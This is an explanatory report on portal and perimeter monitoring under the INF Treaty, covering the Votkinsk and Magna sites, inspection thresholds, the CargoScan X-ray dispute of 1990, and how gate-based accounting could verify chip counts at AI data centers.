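# Portal and perimeter monitoring: from the Votkinsk missile plant to AI data centers

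## What portal monitoring does, and what it would count at an AI facility

Portal and perimeter monitoring is a way to check compliance with an agreement at a site that inspectors may not enter. They watch the boundary and inspect traffic at the gate around the clock, for years if necessary. The best-known case began in 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union each posted inspectors at one of the other's missile plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city in the Urals. They could watch the plant's portals and patrol its perimeter for up to 13 years but could not go in, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official inspection history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Since 2023, researchers have proposed similar monitoring for the data centers where companies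 train and run AI models, so that nobody can move the specialized chips unseen.

By monitoring everything that enters and leaves a closed site through a single gate, an outsider can learn only part of what is inside. The gate records show how the contents have changed, but they yield a total only if the outsider already knew the total when monitoring began. This hardly mattered at Votkinsk, because the Americans didn't need a total, but inspectors at a hall full of AI chips probably would.

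### The parts of the system

The host is the state or operator that runs the monitored site, and the inspecting side is the state or body that monitors it. The perimeter is the boundary around the monitored area, and the portal is a designated exit or entrance where traffic stops for a check. The perimeter can be an ordinary fence, provided that the inspecting side patrols it or covers it with sensors, because monitoring the portal is useful only if nothing can bypass it.

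The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons reused the method. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* defines continuous monitoring as the inspection of containers, launch canisters and vehicles leaving a facility, which doesn't cover what enters. To count the chips in a data hall, inspectors would have to monitor traffic in both directions.

Before a shipment reaches the portal, the host declares what is in it, or at least whether it contains anything that the agreement controls. The monitors then check the declaration by weighing, measuring, scanning or looking inside the shipment. The declaration makes cheating much harder to pass off as an oversight, because a host that hides a controlled item must also make a false statement about that shipment. An agreement can also put the burden of proof on the host. Under the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex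 5 to the Inspection Protocol*, if the host had not declared a controlled missile in a departing vehicle, its escort had to demonstrate to the monitors' satisfaction that there was none.

The system also needs a procedure for disputes, because the two sides will eventually disagree about a crate. The inspection protocol in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* sets out a general procedure. Inspectors first ask the host's escort for clarification. If that fails, the host photographs the object or building in question. If doubt remains, the question and the photographs go into the inspection report, and the matter passes to the governments. The *INF Treaty Text* (1987), hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, includes an article setting up a Special Verification Commission to resolve questions about compliance. The commission consisted of the two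 parties, with no outside judge, so it could resolve a question only if both agreed.

### Output bans and inventories

The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. As NTI's *INF Treaty* notes, the ban applied whether the warhead was nuclear or conventional. Each side had three years to destroy its missiles with ranges above 1,000 kilometers, along with their launchers, and 18 months to destroy the shorter-range ones. From June 1, 1988, neither side could flight-test such missiles or produce them, their stages or their launchers. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, or those with ranges beyond 5,500 kilometers, so Votkinsk could legally go on assembling the long-range SS-25. The treaty ended in August 2019.

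At the plant gate, the production ban became a simpler rule: no banned missile may leave. This is an output ban. If D_X stands for the number of items of type X that have left since monitoring began, the rule is

D_X = 0.

The monitors can judge each departing vehicle by itself, without knowing how many missiles are in the plant or what came out last year. The treaty also forbade the Soviet Union to build a banned missile and leave it in the workshop, which a gate check cannot detect. FAS describes portal monitoring as verifying "one aspect" of the production ban. The gap was tolerable because a missile has to leave the factory before anyone can deploy it.

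So at Votkinsk the Americans did not need a baseline inventory, an agreed count of the items inside on the day monitoring begins. The treaty let each side count missiles at the other's bases and support facilities during the opening months, but not at missile production plants. According to another FAS chapter, Votkinsk was not among the 129 Soviet sites that American teams covered in 114 of these baseline inspections over 60 days.

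An inventory is a different kind of obligation. Here the host declares that a site contains a certain number of items, and the count inside must equal the declared count. An inspecting side that stays at the gate has to work out what the count should be:

expected stock = baseline + arrivals − departures

or, in symbols,

E(t) = B + A(t) − D(t),

where B is the baseline inventory, and A(t) and D(t) are the numbers of items that have entered and left between the first day and time t. A hall that begins with 1,000 servers, receives 40 and sends out 25 should hold 1,015. Nuclear inspectors have long kept accounts of this sort. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, distinguishes the book inventory, which comes from the records, from the physical inventory, which comes from going in and measuring.

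The equation also shows why an inventory needs a baseline. Subtracting B from both sides gives E(t) − B = A(t) − D(t), and monitoring the gate measures only the right-hand side. A hall that started with 1,000 servers and a hall that started with 5,000 produce the same gate record if the same trucks come and go. If the host hid u extra servers when the two sides agreed on the baseline, the true stock is B + u + A(t) − D(t), and monitoring the gate cannot reveal u as long as those servers stay where they are. They count as undeclared hardware, even though they are inside a monitored building.

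Inspectors can get a baseline by going in once and counting, or by starting to watch while the building is still empty, so that B = 0. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, take the same basic approach on a larger scale. They would find the chips at some starting point, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring chip factories, and then keep them under watch. They treat checking what the chips are used for as a separate goal, because a hardware count does not show what the hardware computes.

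One part of the AI task, detecting diversion, resembles the work at Votkinsk. Diversion is the secret removal of declared hardware for use elsewhere, so monitors can search outgoing cargo for undeclared accelerators without a baseline inventory of the site. They need a baseline if the agreement limits how much computing hardware the site may hold, because a chip, unlike a missile, can do all its work without leaving the building.

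Totals alone can miss upgrades. If a host sends out one old server and brings in one new one, E(t) does not change, though the hall may now be much more powerful. NVIDIA, the American chip designer, advertises that its Vera Rubin generation can do AI training with a quarter as many chips. Item accounting deals with this by tracking individual objects. The baseline becomes a list of serial numbers or other marks, and monitors add each arriving object and strike off each departing one. A swap then appears as two entries. Monitors would also detect any of the u hidden servers that left through the portal, because it was never on the list. This works only if the host cannot forge or transfer the marks.

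Missing a truck can also have a longer-lasting effect on an inventory than on an output ban. If monitors enforcing a ban miss one truck, a banned item may have escaped, but their check of the next truck is as good as before. If monitors keeping an inventory miss one, every later value of E(t) may be wrong until somebody recounts. The IAEA builds its approach around this problem. Its safeguards glossary treats accounting as the fundamental measure and seals and cameras as complements. These devices are used partly to confirm that an inventory has not changed since inspectors last verified it, which reduces the need to measure again. An anomaly in a seal or camera does not necessarily mean that material is missing, and the final way to resolve it is to verify the material itself. If the gate camera fails for a night at a hall that inspectors may not enter, the natural remedy is to go inside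 and count, which is what the host wanted to avoid.

### What the monitors would be counting

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, together with the module that carries it. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), which perform large numbers of simple calculations at once. A server is a computer that holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Servers slide into a rack, a steel cabinet a little taller than a person. A hall is the room or building where the racks stand in rows. Heavy equipment reaches the hall through a loading dock, a bay where trucks back up to a door and unload.

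The GB300 NVL72 is a rack that NVIDIA designed and other companies build. According to Lenovo's product guide, updated in May 2026, it holds 72 GPUs in 18 flat servers called compute trays. Each tray is less than 5 centimeters thick, weighs 29 kilograms and contains two circuit boards, each with two GPUs and one ordinary processor. Lenovo doesn't list a board's weight, but the 29 kilograms also include a chassis, cooling plates, fans and drives, so each board must weigh well under 14.5 kilograms. Some servers are bulkier, such as NVIDIA's DGX B300, a more traditional box with eight GPUs that weighs 168 kilograms, or 123 in a version that draws power from a shared bar in the rack.

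| Object | GPUs | Width × height × depth (mm) | Weight | Maker's data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit board from a GB300 tray | 2 | fits inside the tray | well under 14.5 kg (inferred) | Lenovo |
| GB300 compute tray | 4 | 438 × 43.6 × 766 | 29 kg | Lenovo |
| DGX B300 server | 8 | 482.6 × 442 × 904.2 | 168 kg or 123 kg | NVIDIA |
| GB300 NVL72 rack, empty | 0 | 600 × 2,294 × 1,068 | 185 kg | Lenovo |
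| GB300 NVL72 rack, filled | 72 | as above | more than 883 kg (sum of parts) | Lenovo |

The last figure covers the empty rack, the 18 compute trays, nine trays of switches that connect the GPUs, and two smaller network switches, but not the power shelves, pipes and cables. The upper limit comes from Vertiv (2026), which rates its own rack for the previous model, the GB200 NVL72, to hold a static load of 1,600 kilograms. A filled rack therefore probably weighs between 0.9 and 1.8 tonnes. The outer dimensions may not change much in the next generation, since NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 also puts 72 GPUs in a rack and the company presents the design as a seamless transition from earlier ones.

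According to the treaty's data, an SS-20, the main Soviet missile under the ban, weighed 42.7 tonnes in its launch canister, which was more than 19 meters long. That is almost 1,500 times the weight of a compute tray, and the missile needed a special railcar. A tray weighs about as much as a heavy suitcase. Lenovo wants technicians to use a lift when they service one, but two people could carry it out of a door.

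The choice of unit is therefore important. Racks can arrive fully assembled, with all 72 accelerators inside, while replacement trays come packed one at a time. Counting only racks would be easy but would miss a tray that left by itself, and even counting trays would miss a board that a technician had removed from one. Smaller units would also give monitors more to identify at a dock that is usually busy. Lenovo recommends that customers keep spare trays on site equal to at least 2% of those in use, so new trays will keep arriving and failed ones will keep going out for repair. A ban on departures would be hard to maintain, so the monitors would need to log hardware in both directions.

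A "sealed" hall here means one where physical access is closed except at agreed points. One GB300 rack draws about 135 kilowatts and sheds most of the heat into circulating liquid, so power cables and coolant pipes have to cross the boundary, as do network traffic and staff. Accelerators are small enough that someone could carry them through a staff door, so the agreement would have to treat that door as a portal with its own checks or find another way to make sure nobody carries a board through it.

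## The INF Treaty's rules for the Votkinsk exit, 1987–1988

The Votkinsk plant had assembled three of the missile types that the INF Treaty banned, the SS-12, the SS-20 and the SS-23, and it was still assembling the permitted SS-25, which looked much like the SS-20 from outside. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the U.S. government's official history, reports that the two missiles had physically similar first stages, came in canisters of about the same size and weight, and left the plant in similar railcars. A closed railcar at the gate could have held either one, so enforcing the ban on SS-20s leaving the plant depended on the monitors' ability to recognize an SS-20.

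### A difference of 20 centimeters

Article VI of the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States Of America And The Union Of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987) made an exception to the ban on producing missile stages, which allowed for the SS-25. A side could build an unrestricted missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, provided that it built no other such stage. The SS-25's first stage was the one allowed under this exception, so its second stage had to look different and was the one to measure.

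Harahan gives the length of the second stage as 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25. The first figure can't be the length of the whole stage, which the treaty's own data list as 4.60 meters. It is presumably the length of the cylindrical part, without the curved ends, because 307 centimeters is that measurement for the SS-25 in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, in which the two governments recorded the detailed procedures in December 1989.

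The 20-centimeter difference is about 7% of the length, just enough to tell the two missiles apart. When inspectors measured banned missiles elsewhere, the memorandum allowed results within 3% of the declared figure. If the same tolerance applied here, the longest acceptable reading for an SS-20 would be 2.96 meters and the shortest for an SS-25 would be 2.98 meters, so the two ranges would not overlap.

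The inspectors would have to take this measurement on a missile inside a canister inside a railcar. According to Harahan, Soviet negotiators in Geneva proposed letting the Americans use imaging devices to do so. The National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records of the 1987 talks, notes that the proposals for even more intrusive inspections also came mostly from the Soviet side.

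### The inspectors' rights

Under Article XI, the 13 years of monitoring ran from June 1, 1988, when the treaty took effect, and inspectors could start 30 days later. The article named Votkinsk, but the right to monitor covered any plant that did the final assembly of a ground-launched ballistic missile with a stage resembling one from a banned solid-fuel missile. If the Soviet Union had moved SS-25 assembly to another plant, the Americans could have monitored it there, and the Soviets would have had six months to let them set up a permanent system.

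Up to 30 inspectors could live at the site. They had to tell the host before they patrolled the 4.7-kilometer perimeter at Votkinsk. The memorandum allowed patrols only to check that the fence was intact and that the host had not moved anything over or through it. The treaty also gave each side a quota of short-notice inspections, 20 a year at first, but these excluded missile production plants, so none of the treaty's provisions let American inspectors see the assembly floor.

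The host had to route its traffic so that inspectors could monitor it effectively at the boundary. The inspection protocol allowed one portal with at most one rail line and one road, no more than 50 meters apart. Any vehicle that could hold a banned missile had to leave through this portal. The site could have no more than two other exits, with sensors on each, and aircraft could not land inside the perimeter except in an emergency. Votkinsk ended up with one rail line, one road and no other exit. When railcars had to leave the plant just to turn around, the memorandum required two inspectors to accompany them and prohibited unloading on the way.

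### Which vehicles the inspectors opened

The Americans observed and measured every vehicle that left through the gate but inspected only those above a size threshold, the agreed dimensions at which a vehicle or cargo becomes subject to inspection.

Under the protocol, before any shipment large and heavy enough to be a banned missile reached the portal, the host had to declare it and state whether it contained a missile of at least that size and weight. The inspectors could weigh and measure any departing vehicle. A vehicle too small or too light to hold a banned missile left without further inspection. If a vehicle was large and heavy enough but the host had declared no missile, the inspectors could look inside. If they found a container or covered object large enough to be or hide a banned missile, the host had to show that it was not a banned missile and did not contain one.

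Inspectors gave the most attention to vehicles that the host declared to be carrying a large missile, in practice an SS-25. They could measure and weigh the canister, image its contents, and have a limited number of canisters opened.

The treaty did not specify the length threshold at Votkinsk, and this was among the details that delayed ratification in the U.S. Senate. The two governments set it at 14 meters in May 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Announcement From Shultz Was Premature* explains that an SS-20 left the factory with its two stages but without its nose cone, and was 14.66 meters long in that state. The 66-centimeter difference gave the United States a safety margin in case the declared length was wrong.

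The memorandum applied the length limit to vehicles rather than missiles. Railcars shorter than 14 meters, and trucks with cargo sections shorter than that, had "unimpeded passage" once inspectors had measured them. Anything longer had to go through the portal, where the host opened it for inspection. The two sides also agreed not to weigh vehicles, although the treaty allowed it. This exposed the host to more searches, because a long vehicle was no longer exempt from inspection if it was too light. Either side could cancel the arrangement on six months' notice and return to using weight once both sides had agreed on the scales.

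The threshold would have let an SS-20's stages leave separately, since the first was 8.58 meters long and the second 4.60, and either could have fit in a vehicle that inspectors would not open. The treaty's counting rules help explain why the negotiators accepted this gap. If a missile was stored or moved in separate stages, the longest stage counted as a complete missile. The SS-20 traveled whole, in a canister, so inspectors at the gate needed to stop whole missiles. A host that smuggled out the stages would have needed a second, secret plant to assemble them, and portal monitoring at Votkinsk could not have detected that plant.

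### Eight openings a year

The inspectors could have the host open up to eight missile canisters a year. The host removed the front cover and left the missile in place while the inspectors measured the length and diameter of its stages. Under the memorandum, each year was counted from the date the treaty entered into force, so a new allowance of eight began each June 1.

Harahan writes that the openings were meant to calm American fears of an SS-20 hidden in an SS-25 canister, and he calls them a deterrent to cheating. They deterred cheating because the inspectors chose which canisters to open, so the host had to put a missile in a canister and declare it before knowing whether anyone would look.

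How strong the deterrent was depends on how many canisters left each year. If n canisters leave, k of them hold disguised SS-20s, and the inspectors choose eight at random, the chance that they find at least one is

P = 1 − C(n − k, 8) / C(n, 8),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. The fraction is the chance that all eight choices fall on legal missiles. With a single disguised missile the formula reduces to 8/n.

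If 80 canisters leave each year (an assumed number, not a production figure for Votkinsk), the inspectors have an 8/80, or 10%, chance of finding a single disguised missile. If there are ten disguised missiles, the chance of finding at least one is about 67%. The table shows how these probabilities change if the true number of canisters was half or twice as large.

| Canisters leaving per year (assumed) | Chance of finding a single disguised missile | Chance of finding at least one of ten |
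| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 20% | 92% |
| 80 | 10% | 67% |
| 160 | 5% | 41% |

The openings were poor protection against one hidden missile but fairly good protection against a program of hiding many. That was a sensible priority for a treaty that was about to eliminate 654 SS-20s, since one extra missile would have changed little. Several of the SS-20 bases listed in the treaty's data held nine missiles each. Restocking one of those bases within a year would have carried about a 63% risk of discovery, again assuming 80 canisters. Spreading the missiles over a longer period would have helped the host only somewhat, since disguising one a year for 13 years gives a cumulative risk of about 75%.

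These figures assume that the host cannot adapt, but it could, because it would know how many openings the inspectors had used. If they had used all eight by February, they could open no more canisters through the end of May, and the host could wait for such a gap. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to keep at least one opening in reserve until the last shipment of the treaty year.

The Americans also had the right to image every canister that the Soviets declared to contain a large missile, which would have made the random openings a backup. But the X-ray machine was not ready when monitoring began, and the two sides later had a serious dispute over it. Until it worked, inspectors could see the missile inside a canister only by opening it.

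### The Soviet inspectors in Utah

The United States had no plant like Votkinsk because it was not assembling any ground-launched missile with a stage that resembled a banned one. Article XI therefore gave the Soviet Union the right to monitor an agreed former production plant instead. The two sides chose Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, about 15 miles west of Salt Lake City. From 1982 until June 1987, the plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, the main American ballistic missile under the ban. Soviet inspectors began work there in July 1988 to check that production did not resume.

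Harahan describes the plant as a busy industrial site of 185 acres (about 75 hectares), inside a double chain-link fence two miles long and nine feet high that the Hercules company built. The plant still made other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Americans built a single portal road for vehicles large enough to hold a controlled item. Smaller vehicles could also use two other exits.

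The threshold was much lower than at Votkinsk because the Pershing II traveled in separate stages. Its longest stage counted as a missile, and that stage was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. These were the dimensions that the inspectors used at first. The memorandum of December 1989 lowered the length to 3.25 meters and kept the diameter, which gave the Soviet side a margin of 43 centimeters. Lifflander (2012), in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, describes the same rule from the Utah end: the inspectors "painstakingly" checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to contain a banned missile. Plenty of ordinary trucks can carry something 3.25 meters long, so they probably had to look inside far more vehicles with harmless cargo than the Americans did. (Compute trays are so short that at a data center a length threshold would exempt almost nothing.)

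At Magna, the United States presented every declared missile stage above the threshold, and Soviet inspectors could look at it and measure it directly. The Soviet Union did not install an imaging system there. Because its inspectors could examine every stage presented, they did not have to ration eight random openings.

For safety reasons, trucks carrying nitroglycerin or other explosives did not have to stop. The inspectors could measure each type of truck once, and after that the host gave 30 minutes' notice and the inspectors identified the vehicle as it drove through. At the two smaller exits, passenger cars and minibuses were exempt from measurement. Vehicles could enter the site "unimpeded".

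The two sites also depended on each other legally. Under Article XI, if neither side assembled a missile with a lookalike stage for 12 consecutive months after the treaty's second year, both would lose the right to monitor any missile plant unless such assembly started again. This could happen no earlier than June 1991, three years after the treaty took effect. Only the Soviet Union was assembling such a missile, so in practice the decision was Moscow's. It could have ended American monitoring at Votkinsk by stopping SS-25 assembly for a year, but Soviet inspectors would then have had to leave the Utah plant, which no longer made Pershing motors.

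## Running the portal and the dispute over the X-ray machine, 1988–1990

The first American team arrived at Votkinsk on July 2, 1988, and started checking traffic the same day, before any of its permanent equipment was in place. According to Harahan, the inspectors at first lived in a hotel in the city, and Soviet escorts bused them 15 kilometers to the plant for each shift. Their compound covered about 2.5 acres (one hectare) and lay 50 yards in front of the plant's main exit, next to the rail line and road leading out of it. From there they watched the exit and set out to patrol the perimeter.

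Moving from hand measurements to the complete system took almost 21 months. The last piece was CargoScan, the X-ray machine that the United States used to image missiles inside closed railcars. An argument over whether it was ready led to the worst dispute of the site's first three years.

### Staff and shifts

In the first weeks, each shift had a duty officer and three inspectors, who followed an American policy of working in pairs. The Pentagon had decided early to hire contractors for the site because it wanted to keep the military staff of its new On-Site Inspection Agency small. Employees of the Hughes Technical Services Company began to arrive in mid-August 1988, and within a month they made up 23 of the 30 Americans the treaty allowed. They included engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, physician assistants and cooks. The company ran and maintained the equipment, while a few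 military officers stayed in command and dealt with Soviet officials.

Everyone on the inspection team took turns at the gate, whatever their main job. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the team in 1991, described the routine in a letter reprinted in the official history on the Federation of American Scientists site. Several times a week she spent 12 hours in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment, watching what came out of the plant. The inspectors had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound. The Soviet side often refused, and when it agreed, it sent an escort.

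Monitoring a single gate was expensive. Trembley's U.S. Air Force thesis, *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites* (1990), cites an official estimate of $12.4 million for the monitoring system, excluding research and testing. Installing, running and supplying the site from June 1988 to July 1989 cost over $10 million more, and the Soviet Union had yet to bill the Americans for its own work there. Trembley also concluded that American sites in the Soviet Union would have to import almost everything they consumed, including ordinary food.

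### How a railcar left the plant

By the end of March 1990 the whole system was working. The December 1989 memorandum of agreement, available on the Federation of American Scientists site, sets out the procedure for a railcar carrying an SS-25.

At least 30 minutes before the car reached the portal, the plant told the inspectors when to expect it and declared that it held a missile at least as large and heavy as the banned SS-20. The inspectors made sure no other vehicles were in the portal area, closed the barriers around it and opened the one in front of the plant's main gate. The car then rolled out at no more than 10 kilometers per hour. Sensors in the track alerted the inspectors to it in their control room, the Data Collection Center, where they could also watch it on camera.

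The car passed an infrared profiler, which had rows of lights and sensors along both sides of the track. A computer used the readings to calculate the car's outer dimensions. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave as the agency's director, Roland Lajoie explained that the system compared every vehicle's dimensions with those of an SS-20. The profiler could pick out large vehicles but could not tell the two missiles apart.

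A car carrying a declared missile had to stop. The Soviet staff opened it, either outdoors or in a heated inspection building, and the American inspectors went in to measure the length and diameter of the canister. Soviet escorts and linguists were present during all measurements. The inspectors measured each dimension at least twice, and if the two results differed by more than 1%, they kept measuring until two results agreed.

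The Soviet staff then closed the car and moved it to CargoScan, which stood on a short branch of the track. The inspectors attached it to a cable that pulled it past the X-ray beam at 15 to 18 centimeters per second. Soviet staff had put two markers on the outside of the car, and the inspectors turned the beam on when the first came into view and off at the second. The section they were allowed to image was 3.39 meters long, so the beam was on for about 20 seconds.

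The image appeared on a screen, and the inspectors stored it at the portal and made two paper copies. An inspector and a Soviet escort signed each copy for the monthly inspection report, which also contained all the measurements. Each government kept an original of the report. If the image matched an SS-25, the car could leave, and the inspectors reset the barriers and traffic lights. Because both sides had signed the same record, neither could easily claim later that the inspectors had seen something else.

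### What CargoScan was allowed to see

CargoScan measured only the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, to tell an SS-25 from an SS-20. A particle accelerator produced X-rays in a thin vertical fan, about a centimeter wide where it met the railcar, and a bank of detectors on the far side recorded what came through. The picture built up as the car moved past the beam, with each pixel covering 7.2 millimeters of the missile's length. The 20-centimeter difference in length between the two second stages came to about 28 pixels, which left plenty of room for error.

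Soviet officials worried about what else the machine might show. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) reported that, depending on its power and scope, it could reveal details of the rocket motor and the composition of the fuel. The Americans were X-raying the SS-25, a permitted missile and one of the Soviet Union's most modern, to check that it was not a banned one. Soviet officials asked for extensive test results and documents before they would accept the machine, requests that American officials privately called reasonable.

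The memorandum addressed the problem by limiting what the inspectors could image. Lengthwise, they could image the cylindrical part of the second stage plus 25 centimeters at one end and 7 at the other. In height, they could image only two strips, one along the top of the missile and one along the bottom. Everything within 69.5 centimeters of the center line stayed hidden. A solid-fuel motor usually has a central channel there, and an inspector who saw its shape could infer a good deal about how the motor burns. The strips only had to show where the straight walls of the casing ended and the curved ends began. Inspectors could measure the length between those points and the diameter between the top and bottom edges.

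The host had several ways to make sure the Americans stayed inside these limits. It supplied the figures for setting the height of the detectors and checked the adjustment, and it could shield the parts of the missile that were off limits. Before each scan, its staff attached radiation detectors to the railcar's exterior, both within and beyond the permitted zone, and both sides read them afterwards. If the image covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it while the Soviet escorts watched, scan the car again and explain the case in the monthly report. The inspectors also had to tell the host before switching the machine on for a test.

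Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviet side was also wary of how such a powerful X-ray would affect the fuel. The memorandum's figures suggest that a normal scan delivered very little radiation. The dose rate one meter from the source was at most 780 rads per minute, and the railcar's wall had to be at least three meters away, where the rate would be about a ninth of that. Each point on the wall crossed the beam in about a tenth of a second, which works out to roughly 0.13 rad, less than a patient gets from a typical abdominal CT scan. It was still reasonable to argue about the safety procedures, because if the cable had jammed with the beam on, one spot would have received that dose again every tenth of a second.

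Lajoie described the scheme the X-ray machine was meant to defeat, in which the plant would have put SS-20s in sleeves that made them look like SS-25s. He conceded that this "may not be the most likely cheating scenario" at the one Soviet plant with 30 resident Americans. But the alternative, opening eight canisters a year, was weak because, as Lajoie noted, it was hard to see past the third stage to the second even with the front cover off. The two sides were negotiating over an optical instrument for viewing the second stage, and the December 1989 memorandum still left the choice of instrument to a later agreement.

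CargoScan was also adapted for use outside arms control. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) describes a high-energy cargo scanner at the port of Tacoma, Washington, as a "direct descendant" of the Votkinsk system.

### Installing the equipment

The treaty required each host to enable the other side to set up a permanent monitoring system within six months, by December 1, 1988. Most of the equipment came later. The dates below are from Harahan and from two further sections of the same history, on the Federation of American Scientists' pages about the first and second treaty years.

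| Date | State of the system at Votkinsk | Months after the treaty took effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 1988 | Patrols, visual checks and hand measurements begin | 1 |
| January 1989 | Data Collection Center arrives | 7 |
| June 1989 | Infrared profilers, cameras, barriers and traffic lights in use | 12 |
| Mid-November 1989 | CargoScan modules in place | 17 |
| January 1990 | X-ray source installed | 19 |
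| End of March 1990 | CargoScan in regular use | 22 |

Some of the delay came from the weather and the distance. In January 1989 ten American cargo flights brought supplies to Izhevsk, the nearest large city, in temperatures of −38°F (about −39°C). That spring the inspectors moved from the hotel into three dormitories that Soviet builders had put up in the compound.

CargoScan was late for other reasons. It did not exist when the two leaders signed the treaty, and the Los Angeles Times reported that building it had taken longer than expected. Senator Jesse Helms, a prominent critic of arms agreements with the Soviets, complained that it should have been at Votkinsk by December 1988. In June 1989, Soviet officials also still had to approve the technical documents and Soviet engineers had to finish the building, after which the Americans would have to deliver and test the machine, according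 to another part of the history on the Federation of American Scientists site. The memorandum later settled the question of the missed date by stating that the six-month obligation did not stop either side from installing agreed equipment afterwards.

From July 1988 until March 1990, the Americans had to rely on canister openings, and they had at most 16 of them in that time. The U.S. government did not consider its monitoring fully operational until CargoScan was running.

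Each side also chose not to install some equipment it was entitled to. The United States left out scales at Votkinsk, because they would have done little to distinguish the two missiles, and the Soviet Union left out an imaging system at Magna. In general, the Soviet inspectors used simpler tools. The Los Angeles Times reported four television cameras at Magna and 28 at Votkinsk. The Americans had an infrared scanner and a computer, while the Soviets measured vehicles against a pole with black and white stripes. The newspaper listed American technological "overkill" among the lessons of the first year. I think that lesson applies only partly to CargoScan, since a striped pole cannot show what is inside a canister.

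Many of the open questions about equipment went to the Special Verification Commission in Geneva, a two-party body that the treaty had set up to deal with questions of compliance and to agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". It first met in June 1988, and portal monitoring was a major topic for the next 18 months. Problems at the site went first to the two governments and then to the commission, whose work led to the memorandum of December 21, 1989. The memorandum listed the equipment by maker and model, including the traffic lights. It also let the two sides use a different procedure once they had reached preliminary agreement on it, without waiting for the commission's approval.

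### The dispute of March 1990

After the X-ray source arrived in January 1990, American experts tested CargoScan and declared it ready. In late February Soviet officials raised concerns about X-ray safety, the joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each concern and argued that the treaty and the new memorandum already authorized him to use the machine, but the Soviet officials disagreed.

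The memorandum gave some support to both. Under its general rules, inspectors could begin installing and using equipment once the two sides had signed an inventory of it, which supported Peterson. But it also required the two sides, after CargoScan was in place, to test the radiation detectors that would enforce the image's boundaries and to agree on objective criteria for judging whether the machine was working properly. It did not specify whether the Americans could scan missiles before all this was finished.

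On Thursday, March 1, the plant declared that a railcar carrying a missile was coming out. The inspectors looked over the car, measured the canister by hand and confirmed that it held a missile. Peterson then asked for a scan. The Soviet officials refused to move the car to CargoScan because they had not agreed that the machine was operational. The two sides agreed to put the car in the heated inspection building in the American compound, under constant American observation, while their governments discussed what to do.

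It stayed there for eight days. Lifflander remembers the joint watch as relaxed, with the Soviet guards laying their weapons on the floor while the inspectors threw a foam football around. He rejects a claim in The Washington Post that guards had drawn pistols on the Americans. The delay cost the plant money because the Soviet Defense Ministry fined it for late deliveries. The Soviets put the cost at $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay.

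On the evening of Friday, March 9, plant officials announced that the car would leave at once and that more cars would follow without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its right to image the missile. He had photographs taken for the record and asked the Soviet staff to open the canister, which they did. The inspectors could make out three stages by flashlight. An SS-20 has two, so the missile appeared to be an SS-25. The car left without a scan.

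Two more cars with missiles left later that day. The inspectors checked them by hand and objected to the missing scans, but could not stop them. The official history mentions no canister openings for these two. If there were none, the inspectors could rely only on the plant's declaration and the outside of the canisters, and an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister could have left undetected.

Secretary of State James Baker officially protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The official history calls the Soviet action "extremely serious", while Lifflander writes that the Americans classed it as an "ambiguity" in the treaty and not a violation. The two descriptions are compatible because the memorandum had left so much open.

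The governments then sent experts to Votkinsk. George Look, who represented the Secretary of Defense at the Special Verification Commission, led the Americans, and Lev Kokurin, of the defense industry, led the Soviets. They spent five days reviewing the procedures and technical problems with the people who ran the site. They agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do everything the memorandum allowed. In return, the Soviets accepted that the machine was operational. By the end of March the inspectors were imaging the railcars that left the plant.

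The settlement took less than a month, and I think the existence of a fallback did much to keep the dispute manageable.

 

The right to open a canister let the inspectors check the first missile while the argument over the machine went on, although they could not have relied on that right for long. The commission played a less direct part. It had negotiated detailed rules ten weeks before the dispute but had not prevented it, and it could not have ordered the Soviet side to hold the cars.

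The memorandum did have a clear rule for breakdowns. If the inspectors could not repair CargoScan within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan, unless the host or an outside event had caused the fault, in which case the railcar had to wait. A similar rule for a new machine would have covered most of what went wrong in March 1990. It would have needed to list the tests the machine must pass, set a date by which the host must accept it or give reasons for refusing, and specify how inspectors should check shipments until then.

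## Later use of portal monitoring and the limits it showed, 1991–2019

In July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which limited the number of missiles like the SS-25. The INF inspectors at Votkinsk only had to check that each departing missile was a permitted SS-25, but START monitors also had to count them.

### Counting permitted missiles

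START allowed each side 1,100 warheads on road- or rail-mobile intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). It also limited spares for the mobile force to 250 missiles and 110 launchers, so the inspecting side had to know how many missiles were in storage as well as how many were at bases. By contrast, the U.S. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment expected in *Verification Technologies* (1990) that START would not limit the production or storage of silo-based ICBMs.

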